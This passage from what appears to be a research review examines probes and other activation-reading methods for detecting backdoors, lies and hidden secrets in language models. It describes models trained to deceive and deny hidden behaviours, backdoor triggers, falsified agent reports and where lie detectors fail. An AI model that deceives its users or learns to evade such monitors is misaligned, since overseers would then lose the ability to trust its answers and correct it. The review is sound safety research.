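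But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The trigger evidently changed the activations so much that the change was easy to detect, and Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how the researchers planted the backdoor. Training did not push the models to make the change less obvious.

Another experiment tested whether a model keeps tracking a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. A researcher fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100,000 requests to explain a topic, each with an invented biography of the user. If the biography satisfied a decision tree involving gender, employment, age and other details, the explanation had to contain "surprise" or a related word. Before this training, a linear probe was 74% accurate at predicting whether a biography satisfied the tree, partly because it could detect simple facts such as gender. After the training, it was 100% accurate.

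The researcher then trained the model to give ordinary explanations for every biography. The word almost disappeared, but probes still predicted the tree's verdict with about 90% accuracy, and about 85% after longer training. The researcher considered the experiment fairly uninformative because the model might still have been working through the tree, or it might have kept a few intermediate results that correlate with the verdict.

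The experiment shows that changing a model's behaviour can leave much of the underlying computation readable. The second round of training put no penalty on activations, and the trace of the verdict only partly faded even though the model no longer needed it. A human simulator needs the viewer's belief for every answer, so the trace of that belief should last even longer if training puts no pressure on it.

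### Probes for lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. The probe scores each token of a response and averages the scores. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary chat replies, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the chat replies, not the average score of each reply. This gives short replies too little weight. Suppose 2 of 100 ordinary replies are short and score high throughout, and together contain less than 1% of the tokens. A token-based threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate can then fall below both replies' scores and give a 2% rate.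 With the threshold set as the original paper described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses on a role-playing test, down from 96%.

Catching 73.2% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones would be impressive, but it may be less useful than it sounds. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a million replies would produce 732 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of alarms would be correct.

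The models in that test role-played deception because their prompts set up the scenario. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lying with trained lying. They prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia, and found that detection generally worked better on more capable models. They then fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have various hidden behaviours and deny them, which produced 13 dishonest models. One treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine "allée", but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

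The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's output scores on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
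| Another language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 is an inference advantage of only 0.04. But the same probe had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Its accuracy was low because the threshold, chosen on ordinary chat, did not separate the two. Developers would need labelled lies of the right kind to choose a better threshold.

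The two probes failed for different reasons. When the researchers prompted the model to keep the secret about gender instead of training it to, the first probe still scored at chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie at all. The probe that uses a follow-up question scored 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The language model that read the reasoning had an unfair advantage, because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

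A probe with a high AUC can also perform poorly at low false alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents and found an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of falsifying runs when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed them on 1%.

The activations in that test came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents' actions. The probe therefore measured what one model could infer from another's transcript. This may be useful for monitoring, but it does not show whether a probe could detect the deception in Gemini's own activations.

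### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three types of model to use a fact while refusing to reveal it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an instruction encoded in the prompt, and the third gives advice that assumes the user is a man or a woman. The researchers then gave a smaller language model, the auditor, a transcript and some extra evidence, and had it guess the secret.

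Some of the evidence came from activations. The *logit lens* applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which words that layer already favours. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. On ordinary requests, this evidence helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of evidence from the original models, before they had a secret, generally did not help.

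When the auditor's transcript contained a direct question about the secret, a much simpler method usually worked better. The researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. With this method or a similar one, the auditor found the encoded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Evidence from activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it.

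But probes can sometimes read an answer that a model refuses to give. The researcher who ran the "surprise" experiment also asked a model for the median of a list of numbers, sometimes adding that the answer would help with a harmful plan. The model refused in those cases, but probes could read the correct median about as well as when it answered.

Such tests can easily overstate how well a detector works. In an earlier version of the secret-keeping study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two types of model almost entirely on examples related to their secrets. This biased the activations towards the secret, which made methods that read activations unrealistically effective on the secret word. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

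*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that were trained by their developers, not by safety researchers, to censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Like a human simulator, a censored model may give the answer its trainers would approve of instead of the one it has. There is good evidence that the models have the facts. After fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated topics, one model revealed 73% of a list of known facts over ten attempts, up from 26%.

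The researchers trained linear probes on statements unrelated to the censored topics, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did. The probes could still distinguish true from false answers about those topics. But asking the censored model to judge its own answer, presented as another model's, worked about as well as the probes in one model and better in the other. The test left out partly true answers, which made it easier than ordinary use. It is still some of the best evidence that probes can work on dishonesty that was not created for an experiment.

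### Models that describe activations in words

A probe reads only the property its designers chose. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same size:

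h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The oracle learned from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting nearby words. None came from a model trained to keep a secret, but the oracle still identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

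With an oracle, developers could avoid training a separate detector for each property, because they could ask it, for example, whether a viewer would think the diamond is safe. But like any powerful detector, it might infer the viewer's belief from the footage itself. It can also be wrong, as it was about the secret word nearly four times out of five.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no labelled answers, which is attractive for ELK because developers have no labels for conflict questions. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the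 descriptions became more informative as training went on, and the company has used the method in pre-release safety tests of Claude models.

However, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was processing, and that further training does not make these claims rarer. The reward depends on how well the activation can be rebuilt from the description, so a false sentence can persist if the rest of the description is good enough. A description could also leave out a viewer's checks and lose little reward if those checks account for only a small part of the activation.

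### Deciding what counts as a lie

All the studies of lying need examples that researchers can label as honest or dishonest. Smith and colleagues argue that these labels often depend on unsupported claims about what a model believes.

Role-play is one reason deception is hard to label. In a scenario from a widely used honesty test, a model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but it also described its character's posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. A novelist who writes a lying character is not trying to deceive the reader, so it is unclear whether a good deception detector should flag this response.

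A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. The claim was false but may have been sincere. A researcher who checked Gemini's beliefs under an ordinary prompt would have labelled it a lie.

More data might not settle such cases. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and many combinations may explain the same behaviour. Looking only for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, avoids the question of intent but still requires knowing the model's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that many probes described as deception detectors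 are really trained to detect lies.

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by checking the models' written reasoning for their beliefs, but they acknowledge that this is circular. Verifying that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so the tests can include only lies that some method can find, and they are most likely to miss the lies that are hardest to detect.

This objection is strong against claims that a probe detects deception in general, but weaker against results from the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues trained those models on specific rules, so they know which rule each answer should follow, and they also have the correct answers. Similarly, developers who built a human simulator on purpose could label its answers without deciding whether it was lying.

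Even correct labels would not help if, as Smith and colleagues warn, different cases of deception have little in common internally. Their extreme example is a model that is just a huge table of stored responses. Some of the responses might be lies, but nothing in the table's workings would mark them as lies. A full human simulator is a better target for a detector because it runs the same kind of inference for every question. A reporter that had learned a separate shortcut for each type of question would be more like the table.

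### Nothing rewarded hiding from the probes

None of these studies trained a model to hide anything from a detector that reads its activations. Any training pressure was on what the models wrote.

| Models | What training discouraged |
|---|---|
| Quirky models | Correct answers for Bob, where his rule gives a different one |
| Backdoored models | Secure code when the year is 2024 |
| "Surprise" model, second round | Using the word "surprise" |
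| Models prompted to lie | Nothing, since the prompt asks for the lie |
| Secret-keeping models | Revealing the secret |
| Dishonest Qwen models | Admitting the hidden behaviour in the reply |
| Censored models | Candid answers on certain political topics |

Training on outputs can still hide information by accident. In the models with a secret word, fine-tuning strongly suppressed that word in English, and Cywiński and colleagues had more success asking for it in another language. The logit lens reads earlier layers using the model's own final step, so a change that keeps a word out of the output might also make the word harder to find in those layers. A probe trained on the altered activations may not have this problem.

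McCarter's penalty would apply much stronger pressure, because it acts directly on whatever the detector can read. In the earlier example with one activation, the reporter's trace began at u = 0.5 and changed only because of the penalty. The language models in these studies are like that reporter before its first training step. The studies show that models often leave relevant information in their activations in a form that simple detectors can read, which supports premises 2 and 3. They provide almost no evidence for premise 4, which concerns what happens after the penalty starts to act.

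They are more relevant to developers who leave out the penalty and only inspect finished reporters. Such a reporter would be under no more pressure to hide from the detector than a quirky model is, at least until the developers started discarding reporters that failed the inspection.

The probes' failures are more informative about McCarter's scheme than their successes. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested lost much of their accuracy on lies the models had been trained to tell, even though nothing had pushed the models to disguise those lies in their activations. They would probably do no better against a model whose training rewarded it for evading them.
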